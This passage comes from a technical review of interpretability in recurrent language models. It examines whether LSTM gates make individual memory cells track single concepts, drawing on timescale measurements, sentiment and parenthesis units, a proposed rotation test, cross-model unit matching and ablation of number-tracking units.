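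A threshold of 0.9 is also low for long memory, since a cell with a constant forget gate of 0.9 loses 65% of its value in ten steps. One of the quotation cells stayed on for about 230 characters. To keep even half its value for that long without new input, it would need an average forget gate of about 0.997. The error signal reached back only 100 characters during training, so Karpathy and colleagues suspected that such cells first learned from shorter passages and then generalised to longer ones.

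Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, converted each unit's average forget gate f into a timescale:

```
T = −1 / ln(f)
```

A cell's timescale is the number of steps without input after which it still has about 37% of its value. A forget gate of 0.5 gives a timescale of 1.4 steps, 0.9 gives 9.5, and 0.99 gives about 100. In an LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank, some units had timescales of up to about 150 words, but more than 90% of units had timescales below 10 words.

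The team then trained the same kind of network on artificial text in which each word depended only on the one before it. The timescales clustered around a single short value instead of having a long tail. So an LSTM develops a wide range of timescales when the text contains information worth holding for different lengths of time, as the forgetting argument requires, and not simply because each cell has its own gate.

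Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, measured memory without looking at the gates. They gave a word-level LSTM the second part of a sentence, preceded either by its real first part or by an unrelated passage, and checked how quickly each unit's activity became similar in the two cases. Of the 635 units they could measure in the top layer, about 70% had a timescale below 3 words and about 13% had one above 7. A GRU and a smaller LSTM also had few units with long timescales.

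The slow units included one that earlier work had linked to syntax, with a timescale of about 7 words. Two units known to track grammatical number had timescales of only about 3 words. This need not contradict the prediction, because a unit that holds number only between a subject and its verb can have a short average timescale. A bigger difficulty is that almost all of the slow units had no known function, so long memory alone does not make a unit readable. These units may each track one concept that nobody has looked for, or a mixture of several.

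The timing of forgetting also matters. When Chien and colleagues divided the text at a full stop instead of at a comma followed by "and", most units had a timescale near zero. Most units seem to reset together at the end of a sentence, so the full stop gives little reason to separate the concepts they hold. Any pressure to separate them would have to come from forgetting at different times within a sentence, or from the few units that carry information across sentences.

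The two kinds of timescale don't show such differences, because a cell that clears at commas and one that clears at closing brackets can have the same average. Neither team tested the prediction, which would require comparing when pairs of cells forget and then checking whether cells with unusual schedules match single concepts better.

In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained a GRU with 15 units to evaluate expressions such as "ten minus (five plus three)". One way to do this is to track whether the next number should be added or subtracted. Two units changed sharply whenever the operation switched, and the gates showed that some units held their values for a substantial part of the time. But the output layer made little use of one of the two units. The researchers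 also warned that inspecting units one at a time misses anything that several units represent together.

### The objection that gates are half open

Trained gates often keep only part of a value, unlike the gates of (1, 0) in the example, which keep one value and erase the other. Li, He and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training*, recorded the input and forget gates of a German–English translation model on 10,000 sentence pairs. Most gate values were around 0.5.

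Gates with intermediate values considerably weaken the pressure to store one concept per unit. With gates of 0.6 and 0.4, the diagonal code, which spreads each concept across both units, gives 0.5a + 0.1b as the reading of a. Storing each concept in its own unit leaves 60% of a and 40% of b, so the network still has not really kept one and erased the other.

However, a cell with a gate of 0.5 has only 3% of its value left after five steps, so it can hardly hold the long-lived concepts the prediction is about unless the network keeps rewriting them. In slower cells, small differences between the gates compound. If one gate stays at 0.99 and another at 0.9, then after twenty steps the first cell retains 82% of its value and the second 12%. Reading a from the diagonal code would then give 0.47a + 0.35b, so the concepts are badly mixed even though neither gate has come close to closing.

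Gate values also depend on the layer. Li and colleagues took theirs from the first layer of the decoder, the part of the model that produces the translation. The first layer of Karpathy and colleagues' networks also had diffuse gates, but gates in higher layers were often nearly open or nearly closed. Karpathy and colleagues saw this difference in all their models but could not explain it. This weakens the objection for higher layers, but does little to answer it for the sentiment unit, whose network had only one layer.

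Li and colleagues also changed the training to push the input and forget gates toward 0 or 1. They added random noise to each gate's input and made the sigmoid steeper, which favours settings that leave the gate clearly open or closed. Perplexity on the Penn Treebank improved from 57.3 to 56.1, and translation scores rose slightly. Performance dropped when they also pushed the output gates toward 0 or 1.

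In the resulting translation model, the forget gates had low values mainly at function words, punctuation and clause boundaries. The team called these gates interpretable, but the values were averages over all units in the layer, so they show when the layer as a whole forgets, not whether different cells forget different things. If selective forgetting does align concepts with units, this model's memory cells should be easier to label than an ordinary LSTM's, but Li and colleagues did not check this.

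### Cells that count

Some of the clearest dedicated cells appear in networks that count. In *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) explain how an LSTM can count with one cell per counter. The forget gate stays at 1, so the cell keeps its count. When the input gate is also at 1, a proposal of 1 raises the count and a proposal of −1 lowers it. When the input gate is at 0, the count does not change. These values are all at the ends of the gates' and the proposal's ranges, which makes them relatively easy to learn and to keep stable.

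A GRU cannot count in this way. Its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate value between −1 and 1, so a unit that starts in that range never leaves it. A GRU unit could count in very small steps, but it would need precise intermediate gate values.

Weiss and colleagues trained networks with 10 units to recognise strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, up to 100 of each, and strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, up to 50 of each. The LSTM was right on 100% of test strings of the first kind and 98.6% of the second, against 87.0% and 86.9% for the GRU. The LSTM had one clear counting cell for the first task and two for the second, while the GRU's units had no clear counting role. *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) also found that GRUs count less well than LSTMs.

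The GRU makes it hard to explain readable units by elementwise gates alone. It has a gate for each unit, and its equations single out the axes just as the LSTM's do, but its units were much harder to read. Small GRUs can even distinguish items by the size of a value instead of by which unit carries it.

Nor is selective forgetting a good explanation for the LSTM's two counters. While the network counts, both forget gates should be at 1, and gates that are always equal do not favour the axes. The tanh between the cell and the hidden state offers a better reason. Suppose counter p is at 0 or 1 and counter q is at 20. Along the diagonals, the cells contain

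```
p = 0:   (14.14, −14.14)
p = 1:   (14.85, −13.44)
```

After the tanh, both pairs are (1, −1) to eleven decimal places, so the rest of the network cannot detect whether p has reached zero. If p has a cell to itself, the tanh gives 0 in one case and 0.76 in the other. Weiss and colleagues make the related point that an LSTM with tanh cannot reliably compare two counters. Giving a quantity its own cell can thus help an LSTM for a reason that has little to do with forgetting.

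Erasing by subtraction can also leave errors behind, as it did in the trained counters. The gates were not fully open or closed, so a cell might rise by 0.99 for each a and fall by only 0.98 for each b. These errors added up over long strings, and beyond 256 a's the LSTM began to accept strings with one b too many. A forget gate near 0 would have removed the accumulated error along with the count.

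### Experiments that change the gates

If gates cause concepts to align with single units, changing the gates should change how readable the units are. Several teams have altered the gates or the memory, but for reasons other than testing this.

In *Ordered Neurons*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2018) wanted an LSTM to reflect how phrases nest inside larger phrases. They ranked the cells in a fixed order and added "master" gates that, when they erase a high-ranking cell, also erase all the cells ranked below it. High-ranking cells can then hold information about a whole sentence, while low-ranking ones hold information about the current phrase. The master gates are soft in practice, so the rule holds only approximately.

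This should sort concepts by how long they last, if the forgetting argument is right. It won't necessarily give each concept its own cell, because the master gates act on blocks of cells, ten at a time in the language model. Each cell still has its ordinary gates, but these take effect only where the master forget and input gates overlap. The network reached a perplexity of 56.17 on the Penn Treebank, compared with 57.3 for a strong standard LSTM. Shen and colleagues tested it on language modelling, parsing, grammar and logical inference, but none of these tests measures what a single cell represents. According to *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), the most important property of the master gates is that they operate at several timescales, and ordinary gates can be initialised with a similar range.

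Mahto and colleagues fixed the constant terms of the input and forget gates in the first two of the network's three layers, so that each unit there had a chosen timescale throughout training. Perplexity on the Penn Treebank fell from 61.4 to 59.7, mostly because the network predicted rare words better. They then disabled the second layer's units in groups of 50. Disabling the slow groups did the most harm to predictions of rare words, while disabling the fastest groups did the most harm to predictions of the most common words. Information therefore went to units with a suitable timescale, but a group of 50 can do this even if no single unit in it has a meaning of its own.

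*RotLSTM* (Velici and Prügel-Bennett, 2021) comes closest to testing the two-unit example. It adds a rotation after the forget and input gates, turning each pair of neighbouring cells by an angle that the network recomputes at every step. Such a network could store two concepts along the diagonals, rotate them onto the axes just before erasing one, and then rotate the other back. Concepts would no longer have to stay on the axes between erasures, so the forgetting argument predicts less readable cells than in an ordinary LSTM.

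Velici and Prügel-Bennett compared the two designs on 20 simple question-answering tasks. Accuracy rose from 70.3% to 90.5% on questions about size and from 62.7% to 76.7% on counting, but changed little on many other tasks. The angles showed that the network used the rotations. However, the study did not measure what individual cells represented, so it did not test the prediction.

In the same paper, adding rotations to a GRU brought no general improvement. This result is less relevant here because the GRU version rotates only the copy of the old state that goes into the candidate state. The update gate still acts on the unrotated state, so the pressure to store one concept per unit should remain.

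### Specialisation without gates

Units can also specialise for reasons other than gating. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) studied networks with a penalty on activity, which cannot be negative, like the firing rate of a nerve cell. They proved that if such a network represents independent factors linearly and keeps its total variance fixed, the representation with the lowest penalty has no unit that mixes factors, though several units may represent the same factor. In their small linear networks, removing any one of the constraints on activity and weights led to mixed units.

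Giving each factor its own unit can lower the penalty, because each unit needs a constant added to it to stay above zero and the penalty grows with the square of that constant. Suppose two uncorrelated factors range from −1 to 1. Two separate units each need a constant of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A unit that adds the factors needs a constant of 2 if both can be at −1 together, for a penalty of 4. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) describes this result in terms of symmetry, saying that activity that cannot be negative breaks rotational symmetry.

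Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out when mixing carries a smaller penalty. If the two factors are never both near −1, and their sum never falls below −1.2, the penalty for a mixed unit is only 1.44. The result therefore depends mostly on which combinations of extreme values occur, and the factors need not be statistically independent.

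Dorrell and colleagues extended this to recurrent networks without gates. They trained linear networks to produce two waves at once. When one wave was exactly twice as fast as the other, the fast wave was always at its highest when the slow one was at its lowest, so the two were never at their lowest together, and the units mixed them. When the ratio of their frequencies was irrational, nearly every combination eventually occurred, and separate units represented the two waves. Recurrent networks with ReLU gave similar results.

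The theory does not apply directly to these LSTMs, because their memory cells can be negative and the language-modelling objective does not penalise activity. The theory does show that a recurrent network can develop specialised units without gates.

The two explanations also make different predictions. Suppose a network must remember a subject's number and gender until the verb, then forget both. Because the network forgets both at the same time, selective forgetting gives no reason to store them in separate units. But all combinations of number and gender can occur, so a network that meets Dorrell and colleagues' conditions should separate them.

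## Testing a unit against arbitrary directions and allowing for the search

Selective forgetting and a penalty on activity are both reasons for concepts to line up with single units. Before comparing these reasons, we need to know how closely units in trained networks match concepts, and whether random directions would match about as well. The sentiment unit is a good place to start because it has published accuracy figures.

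### How the sentiment unit turned up

Radford and colleagues were interested in sentiment from the start. They trained the network on 38 billion bytes of Amazon reviews because the reviews resembled the texts they planned to test it on. Their probe, a simple classifier that predicts sentiment from a weighted sum of the units, was right 91.8% of the time on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains sentences from film reviews. The best earlier system, a combination of 30 models, had reached 90.2%.

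The team found the sentiment unit through the probe's few large weights. To test the unit alone, they fitted a threshold to its value and classified each review as favourable or unfavourable according to which side it fell on. On IMDB, a set of full-length film reviews, this classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for the probe with all 4,096 units. They took the small gap to mean that almost everything the network retains about sentiment is in that unit.

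The small accuracy gap between the sentiment unit alone and all units together shows that the other units add little, but they could still hold the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, re-examined the released weights and found a good deal of sentiment information elsewhere in the state. The gap was also wider on short texts. With their data split, the unit alone scored 88.5% on the Treebank sentences, and all units together scored 91.8%.

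They also tested how well the label "sentiment" fits. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Treebank test sentence cut the full probe's accuracy from 91.8% to 52.2%. One added word made little difference to the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten reduced accuracy to 50.3%. These results are for all units together, but they are consistent with the original description of the sentiment unit as a running estimate of local sentiment. The final state seems to reflect the tone of the latest words more than the review's overall verdict.

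### Why an L1 penalty favours axes

A probe's training includes a penalty on large weights, which keeps it from fitting accidents of the sample. Two penalties are common:

```
L1:  |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|
L2:  w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²
```

Suppose sentiment lies along unit 1 of a two-unit network, and the probe uses the weights (1, 0). The L1 and L2 penalties are both 1. If we rotate the state by 45 degrees, the probe needs the weights (0.71, 0.71) to make the same predictions. The L2 penalty is still 1, but the L1 penalty rises to 1.41. With 4,096 units, a direction picked at random has an L1 penalty about 51 times that of an axis, while the L2 penalties are equal.

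*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) proves that logistic regression with an L2 penalty makes the same prediction if all the training examples and the test example are rotated together. With an L1 penalty, the prediction can change. The paper also shows that when only a few inputs matter, the number of labelled examples needed with L1 grows with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. For any method whose predictions are unaffected by such rotations, there are problems with a single relevant input in which the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs. In simulations with 100 examples and one relevant input, the L1 error stayed very low even with 1,000 inputs, while the L2 error rapidly approached 50%.

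An L1 probe can make a concept look more local than it is. If one unit carries sentiment strongly and two hundred carry it weakly, the probe may give the weak ones a weight of zero. Sajjad and colleagues report that, across the literature, researchers who use L1 find a few specialised units, those who use L2 find groups of units, and a mixture of the two penalties can pick up both.

The 92.30% does not depend on the penalty, because a threshold on a single unit doesn't use one. The choice of L1 is also a hint that sentiment lies near an axis. Radford and colleagues preferred L1 because it worked better than L2 when they had very few labels. With L1, 11 labelled sentences were enough to match an earlier system that used 6,920. Rotating the state would not change how well an L2 probe does, but an L1 probe should lose its advantage if sentiment lay in a random direction. So the sentiment direction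 probably depends mostly on a small number of units, though this comparison can't show whether that number is one or twenty.

### The rotation test

A direct test compares the network's own axes with arbitrary ones:

1. Run the network over labelled texts and record the vector for each text, in the form in which the probe reads it. For the sentiment unit, this is the final cell state after tanh.
2. Fit a threshold to every unit on one part of the texts, pick the unit with the highest accuracy, and measure that unit on the rest.
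3. Draw a random rotation and apply it to all the recorded vectors. Each new coordinate is now a weighted sum of all the old units. Search the new coordinates in exactly the same way and again keep the best.
4. Repeat step 3 with, say, a thousand rotations.
5. Compare the real unit with the thousand winners.

The test rotates only the recorded vectors and leaves the network unchanged. The search after rotation has to cover as many coordinates as the original search. Otherwise, the comparison would favor the real unit, because it would be the best of 4,096 compared with a single random direction. It also helps to report the accuracy of an L2 probe on all coordinates, which is the same for every rotation and shows how much information about the concept the vectors contain.

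A few very active units can distort the comparison because they contribute to every rotated coordinate. Scaling all units to the same variance beforehand removes this effect, and a careful test would include results with and without scaling. De Varda and colleagues made this general kind of comparison for language models.

### What chance alone would give

We can estimate the result for arbitrary axes without a network. If the concept's direction is a vector of length 1, its coordinate on a unit's axis is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The squares of all n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate of a random direction is about 1/√n in size, or 0.016 for 4,096 units.

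The best-matching axis does better than the typical one because it is the largest of many. For a random direction, the coordinates behave almost like independent draws from a bell curve. The largest of 4,096 such draws is usually about 3.8 standard deviations from zero, and the largest of 650, a common layer size in word-level LSTMs, about 3.3. This gives

```
n = 4,096:   3.8 / √4096 ≈ 0.06
n = 650:     3.3 / √650  ≈ 0.13
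```

So in a large network, even the best axis is almost at a right angle to a random direction.

Converting a cosine into an accuracy requires an assumption about everything else in the state. The simplest is that all other variation is equally large in every direction and causes the probe's errors. If the full probe is then right 92.88% of the time, an axis with a cosine of 0.06 is right about 53% of the time. The sentiment unit's 92.30% would require a cosine of about 0.97, or an angle of 14 degrees. Under this assumption, the unit's accuracy rules out a random direction.

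### When a concept dominates the state

This assumption may be badly wrong, though, because the probe's errors may come mostly from reviews whose sentiment the network misclassifies rather than from interference by other information. In that case, sentiment could account for much of the state's variation, and a unit that picks up only 6% of the movement could still show clearly how the network classified the review.

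Suppose sentiment accounts for 30% of the total variance of the final states and points in a random direction, with the remaining variance spread evenly across all directions. The best of the 4,096 units would then score about 92.3% and the full probe 92.88%, which match the published figures. A single unit scoring almost as well as the full probe therefore doesn't prove that the concept is axis-aligned. The scores of the other units would help distinguish the two cases. With a random direction, about 175 units would score at least 85%, and a typical unit would score about 65%. If sentiment were on one axis only, all the other units would score near 50%.

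The real network seems to lie between these extremes. Donnelly and Roegiest fitted a classifier to each unit separately and found that many units predicted sentiment poorly, but some rivalled the sentiment unit. They then trained classifiers on 1,000 random sets of 100 units. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment unit on the Treebank sentences, although only about one in 41 such sets would include that unit. If sentiment pointed in a random direction and all other variation were even, 100 random units would reach only about 59%. So the assumption behind the chance level of 53% fails for this network, and the true level could be much higher.

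Some of their other results suggest that one unit is special. When they retrained the network from scratch, one unit again had a much larger weight in the probe than the rest. Its sign was the opposite of the original's, as in a separate reproduction by Nvidia, but this difference is harmless because a sign flip is one of the few changes of coordinates that an LSTM's equations permit. The repeated result is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but a dominant concept could also produce a strong unit every time. More units had large weights when they averaged the states over the whole text instead of using the last one, so the concentration also depended on which vector they probed.

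Neither Radford and colleagues nor Donnelly and Roegiest ran the rotation test on the sentiment model, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. The test would take little work, because the weights are public, the labelled reviews are standard, and no network would have to be trained.

### Units that recur across translation models

Researchers can also test the axes without starting from a concept. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, trained 18 LSTM models on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and three reproduced the English. The three models for each target language learned from different sets of 500,000 sentences. For each of the 500 units in the top layer of the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, the team looked for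 the unit in any other model whose values correlated most strongly with it, then ranked the units by the strength of that correlation. *Convergent Learning* (2015) had earlier tried to match the units of separately trained image networks one to one.

Bau and colleagues ranked the units before examining what the top ones did. In one English–Spanish model, two of the highest-ranked units tracked a word's position in the sentence, which explained 92% of the variance of one unit and 88% of the other. Another model had a unit that few people would have thought to look for. It responded to numbers only at the start of a sentence, perhaps to detect list items.

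They also checked for units that respond inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets, similar to the cells Karpathy and colleagues had reported. They scored each unit by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the unit detects most of the relevant words with few false alarms. In 13 of the 15 translation models, the best unit scored between 0.54 and 0.76, and the second best between 0.25 and 0.44. Each of these 13 best units ranked in the top 37 of its network's 500. The other two models had no dedicated unit. Their best units scored 0.37 and 0.38, barely above the second best. All 15 networks had the same kind of gates, so gates evidently don't guarantee a dedicated unit, even for a property that usually has one.

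A unit for verb tense in an English–Arabic model had counterparts in the other translation models. Its absolute correlation with the best match was 0.66 among the other Arabic models, between 0.50 and 0.69 for each of the other target languages, and at most 0.33 in the models that only copied English. Copying a sentence does not require a network to work out its tense, so the task influences which concepts have a unit.

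### What recurrence says about the axes

If training left the axes arbitrary, two networks could hold the same information and still have no matching units, because each would have its own random rotation. With 500 units and equal variance in every direction, a unit's best match in another network would have a correlation of only about 0.14. The tense and parenthesis units are therefore evidence that something fixes the axes in these LSTMs.

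Matches between units in different networks are weaker evidence than a rotation test would have been. A dominant concept raises the correlations expected by chance between networks, just as it raises chance accuracy within one network, and Bau and colleagues did not compare their matches with those of rotated axes. Position in the sentence may well be a dominant concept, since several of the top units in the English–Spanish model tracked it. Dominance is a less likely explanation for the parenthesis units, because a dominant concept should also produce strong runners-up, and the runners-up to these units were weak.

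Much of what the networks had in common did not align with individual units. Bau and colleagues also used a method that matches arbitrary directions across the networks, and removed the most widely shared ones from an English–Spanish model. Removing five directions lowered the translation score by 15 points, while a drop of 15 to 20 points required removing 50 top-ranked units. The top directions mostly identified particular words. The team suggested that a word takes many units to represent because it has many properties, while position is simple enough for a few.

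Finding the same units across models also doesn't show what causes them. All 18 models had gates, but they also used tanh and learned very similar tasks. *Contravariance Theory* attributes special axes to the task, because harder tasks leave networks less freedom in how they solve them. If this is right, networks without gates should develop the same recurring units when they learn the same translation task. Bau and colleagues left other architectures to future work.

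A network can depend on its axes even if its units represent different things in every training run, so a lack of matching units does not mean that the axes are arbitrary. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated the layers of a trained image classifier one after another, freezing each layer after its rotation and retraining the later ones. Retraining could not make up for the rotations, and the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained, so the axes mattered. Yet even the best pairing of units from separately trained networks gave lower correlations than in untrained networks, except at the smallest width.

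*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reached a more favourable result for image networks with a different baseline. It gradually rotated the axes and concluded that units in separately trained networks match better than chance, even between different architectures. The two findings are compatible because rotation tests whether the trained axes are special, while comparison with an untrained network tests whether training has made the units more alike. Rotation is the relevant baseline for the explanation by gates, and the LSTM studies lack it.

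### Selection among units

Reporting the best of 4,096 units can overstate how well it tracks sentiment, partly because of luck in the sample. On 1,000 labelled reviews, a unit unrelated to sentiment would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the best of 4,096 such units would score about 56%. The sentiment unit's 92.30% is far above that, and the retrained copies rule out luck for practical purposes.

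The other part is the chance that some axis happens to lie near the concept's direction, which the cosine of 0.06 measures. Even with many units to choose from, this could account for the sentiment unit only if sentiment dominated the state enough for a small cosine to suffice. Selection among units therefore remains a possible explanation for the sentiment unit's high accuracy, but a poor one for the parenthesis units, whose runners-up are weak.

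### Selection among concepts

A researcher can also look at a unit first and then name what it does. Karpathy and colleagues found their cells for quotations, line lengths and code indentation this way, and showed the examples that made sense. Sajjad and colleagues note that the method is subjective, doesn't scale to an entire network, and handles units with several roles badly.

Considering more concepts raises the chance level only a little. If a thousand concepts all pointed in random directions, the best match between any of them and any of 4,096 units would still have a cosine of only about 0.08. With 650 units it would be about 0.19. A bigger danger is that the concept fits the cell only loosely. Someone who sees a cell switch on inside several quotations may overlook the quotations where it stays off, and someone who names the concept after seeing the examples can adjust it to fit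 them. Measuring the cell on new text would settle this, but the 2015 paper shows coloured passages and gives no accuracy figures for its cells.

The later search for parenthesis units partly makes up for this. Karpathy and colleagues had already reported quotation and bracket cells, so Bau and colleagues were testing a known idea on new networks, and it held in 13 of 15. Sentiment was also a planned target, but a promising one, because the training text consisted entirely of reviews. Radford and colleagues also tested the network on detecting subjectivity, recognizing paraphrases and rating how closely two sentences are related in meaning, but they reported a dedicated unit only for sentiment.

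Selection among concepts is therefore unlikely to account for the best cases, but it can easily make them look typical. Karpathy estimated that only about 5% of cells had learned something interesting and readable, and he could not interpret what a large portion did. In an LSTM with three layers of 512 cells, 5% would be about 75 cells. He made the estimate by inspection, without a stated criterion or a second judge, so the true share could be quite different. Still, every LSTM cell has gates, so if gates make cells readable, we need to explain why most cells are unreadable. The argument from selective forgetting partly explains this, because it predicts dedicated cells only for concepts with their own schedules.

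### Selection among networks

The most important comparison for gates is between networks with and without them, but the published examples don't allow it. Karpathy and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs of several sizes, with one to three layers, on *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel's source code. They reported test results for 66 networks, but the readable cells they displayed all came from their best LSTMs.

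Poor performance does not explain why the paper showed no GRU units. A three-layer GRU had the lowest test loss on both texts, 1.077 against 1.082 for the best LSTM on the novel and 0.829 against 0.840 on the code. The plain networks did clearly worse, and the results table has none in the largest size. Showing only LSTM units was reasonable in an analysis of LSTMs, but the absence of readable GRU and plain units from the paper is not evidence either way about whether they exist.

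Radford and colleagues considered many recurrent designs for the sentiment model and compared smaller candidates by how well they predicted text after one pass through the data. They discovered the readable units only after they had chosen the multiplicative LSTM. This makes it less likely that they happened to pick an unusually readable network, but it doesn't show whether the rejected designs also had readable units.

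Networks without readable units seldom attract attention, but *LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task exhibits representations of level-k thinking* (Stepanik, 2023) describes one. It is an LSTM with only 50 units, trained on games of Rock-Paper-Scissors between people and a computer program. The program played at one of three levels. At level 0 it chose its moves at random with fixed probabilities, at level 1 it played the best response to a level-0 opponent, and at level 2 it played the best response to a level-1 opponent. Excluding deliberately random moves, the network predicted the program's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing.

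A second, small network could identify the program's level from the 50 hidden values in more than 99% of test cases after a few rounds. But when Stepanik plotted each unit separately, none was obviously related to the level or to anything else relevant to the game. Stepanik concluded that a combination of units encoded the level, possibly nonlinearly. If the level lay along a random direction, the closest of the 50 units would have a cosine of about a third with it, so some units should have looked at least vaguely related to the level by chance.

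This is only a weak counterexample to the idea that gates are sufficient. Stepanik judged the units by eye and did not measure how well each one predicted the level. The plots showed the hidden state h, while Radford and colleagues found the sentiment unit in the cell state c. The program also kept the same level for a whole block of rounds, and the network trained on stretches of eight rounds. The network therefore never had to erase the level and keep something else, so by the forgetting argument the level did not need a unit of its own.

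Readable units could seem characteristic of LSTMs simply because researchers usually look for them there, even if every kind of network has a few. The networks that Karpathy and colleagues trained would have allowed a fair first check, because the three kinds had nearly equal numbers of parameters at each size and learned from the same text.

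## Removing units to see what is local and what is distributed

A probe can read a concept from a unit even if the network never uses that unit for the concept. To find out whether the network uses the unit this way, researchers ablate it, which means they fix its value, usually at zero, run the network again and measure what changes. The survey by Sajjad and colleagues also distinguishes probes, which find units that have learned a concept, from ablation, which connects units to the model's predictions.

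Ablation also avoids a weakness of accuracy figures. If a concept dominates the state, a unit can predict it well even when the concept points in a random direction, but removing that unit would hardly matter. In a layer of 650 units, the cosine between that unit and the concept's direction would be only about 0.13. If the network reads the concept along the same direction it stores it, zeroing the unit removes a share of the signal equal to the square of the cosine, which is less than 2%, however dominant the concept is. So if a network loses an ability when it loses one unit, the ability depended on that axis in particular.

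### How a removal can mislead

A network may use a unit even if removing that unit does no damage. If two units hold the same information, the network may work with either one, and only removing both does damage. Testing every group of units is infeasible, since 1,300 units form about 844,000 pairs and 365 million groups of three.

In transformers, later components can partly make up for the loss of an earlier one. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), this makes ablation an unreliable measure of a component's importance, although the most important components still tend to stand out because the compensation is usually incomplete. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, traced the effect to components that already counteract the earlier one in the intact model. When the earlier component's signal weakens, their counteracting effect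 weakens too, so nothing new has to switch on. This was true of 52 of the 81 components they tested in four language models. An LSTM's units influence one another at every step, so some could counteract others in a similar way.

Zero can also be an unusual value for a unit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it arbitrary because there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) adds that the states zeroing produces typically don't occur in training, unless the training switched off whole layers at random. The unit can instead be set to its average value or its value on a different input.

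The effect of setting a unit to zero depends on how the unit represents the concept. If a unit is at −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, zero is halfway between them and erases the distinction. If it is at −1 for singular and 0 for plural, setting it to zero during a singular sentence gives it the value it would have in a plural sentence. Ahmad and colleagues place such interventions on a scale from 1 for the intact signal to −1 for the opposite one. The first removal is at 0 on this scale and the second is at −1, though both set the unit to zero. LSTMs have both kinds of unit for tracking grammatical number.

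Finally, the test has to be hard enough. To choose between "greets" and "greet" after "the boy", a network only needs the number (singular or plural) of the last noun. Removing a unit that stores the subject's number across other nouns will not affect the network's choice in such a sentence.

### Two number units among 1,300

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) removed each unit of an LSTM, one at a time. The network had two layers of 650 units and had learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia text, with no special training in grammar. The team built test sentences from templates, 600 for each combination of template and grammatical number. They counted an answer as correct if the network gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%.

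Two second-layer units stood out. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with a dash where the removal lowered performance by less than 10%.

| Type of sentence | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
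| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| Sentences from real text | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Removing any other unit did not consistently lower accuracy on the hard sentences to around chance. An arbitrary axis should account for less than 2% of the signal, so these results are much stronger evidence of alignment than a probe's accuracy. As a control, the easy sentences show that zeroing the units did not simply break the network. The main findings also held in networks with other random starting weights and settings.

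The sentences from real text revealed unit 776 but not unit 988, presumably because too few of those sentences had a singular subject followed by a plural noun. That test alone would have suggested that the network had a plural unit but no singular one.

Each of the two units signals only one grammatical number. When the subject is plural and unit 776 is set to zero, neither unit signals a number, so the verb form depends on the rest of the network.

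### One unit through a sentence

The gates of unit 988 show how it carries the subject's number in "the boy near the cars greets":

1. At "boy", the forget gate drops and clears the cell. The input gate opens and the proposal is negative, so the cell becomes negative. At "boys", the input gate would have stayed nearly shut.
2. Over the following words, the forget gate stays close to 1 and preserves the value, while the input gate closes.
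3. At "cars", the input gate is shut, so the plural does not enter the cell. The next word is the verb, so the output gate opens and the negative value appears in the hidden state. The weights from this unit to singular verbs are also negative. Multiplying the two gives a positive number, which raises the probability of "greets".

The one difference from this scheme is that the trained unit's input gate is still partly open at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun determines the number. The partly open gate also explains how the cell falls below −1 before the verb. A proposal can't go below −1, so a cleared cell needs more than one write to get there.

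The gates need a signal that the subject's verb is still to come. To find units that track sentence structure, the team trained a probe to predict how many phrases are open at each word. One of the units the probe relied on, 1150, becomes positive at the subject, stays positive until the main verb and then drops abruptly, even if a clause with its own verb comes in between. Its weights to the forget gates of units 776 and 988 are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming weight, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below it. While unit 1150 is positive, it thus pushes both cells to keep their contents and block input from new nouns. Removing the structure-tracking units as a group hurt performance on sentences with a noun between subject and verb.

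### Number over short distances

The network still handled the easiest sentences after any single unit was removed, so it had to hold the subject's number outside units 776 and 988 too. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read that number from the cell states when the subject appeared, leaving out those two units. They then tested the classifier on later words in sentences whose second noun differed in number from the subject. On their scoring scale, 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means every answer is reversed.

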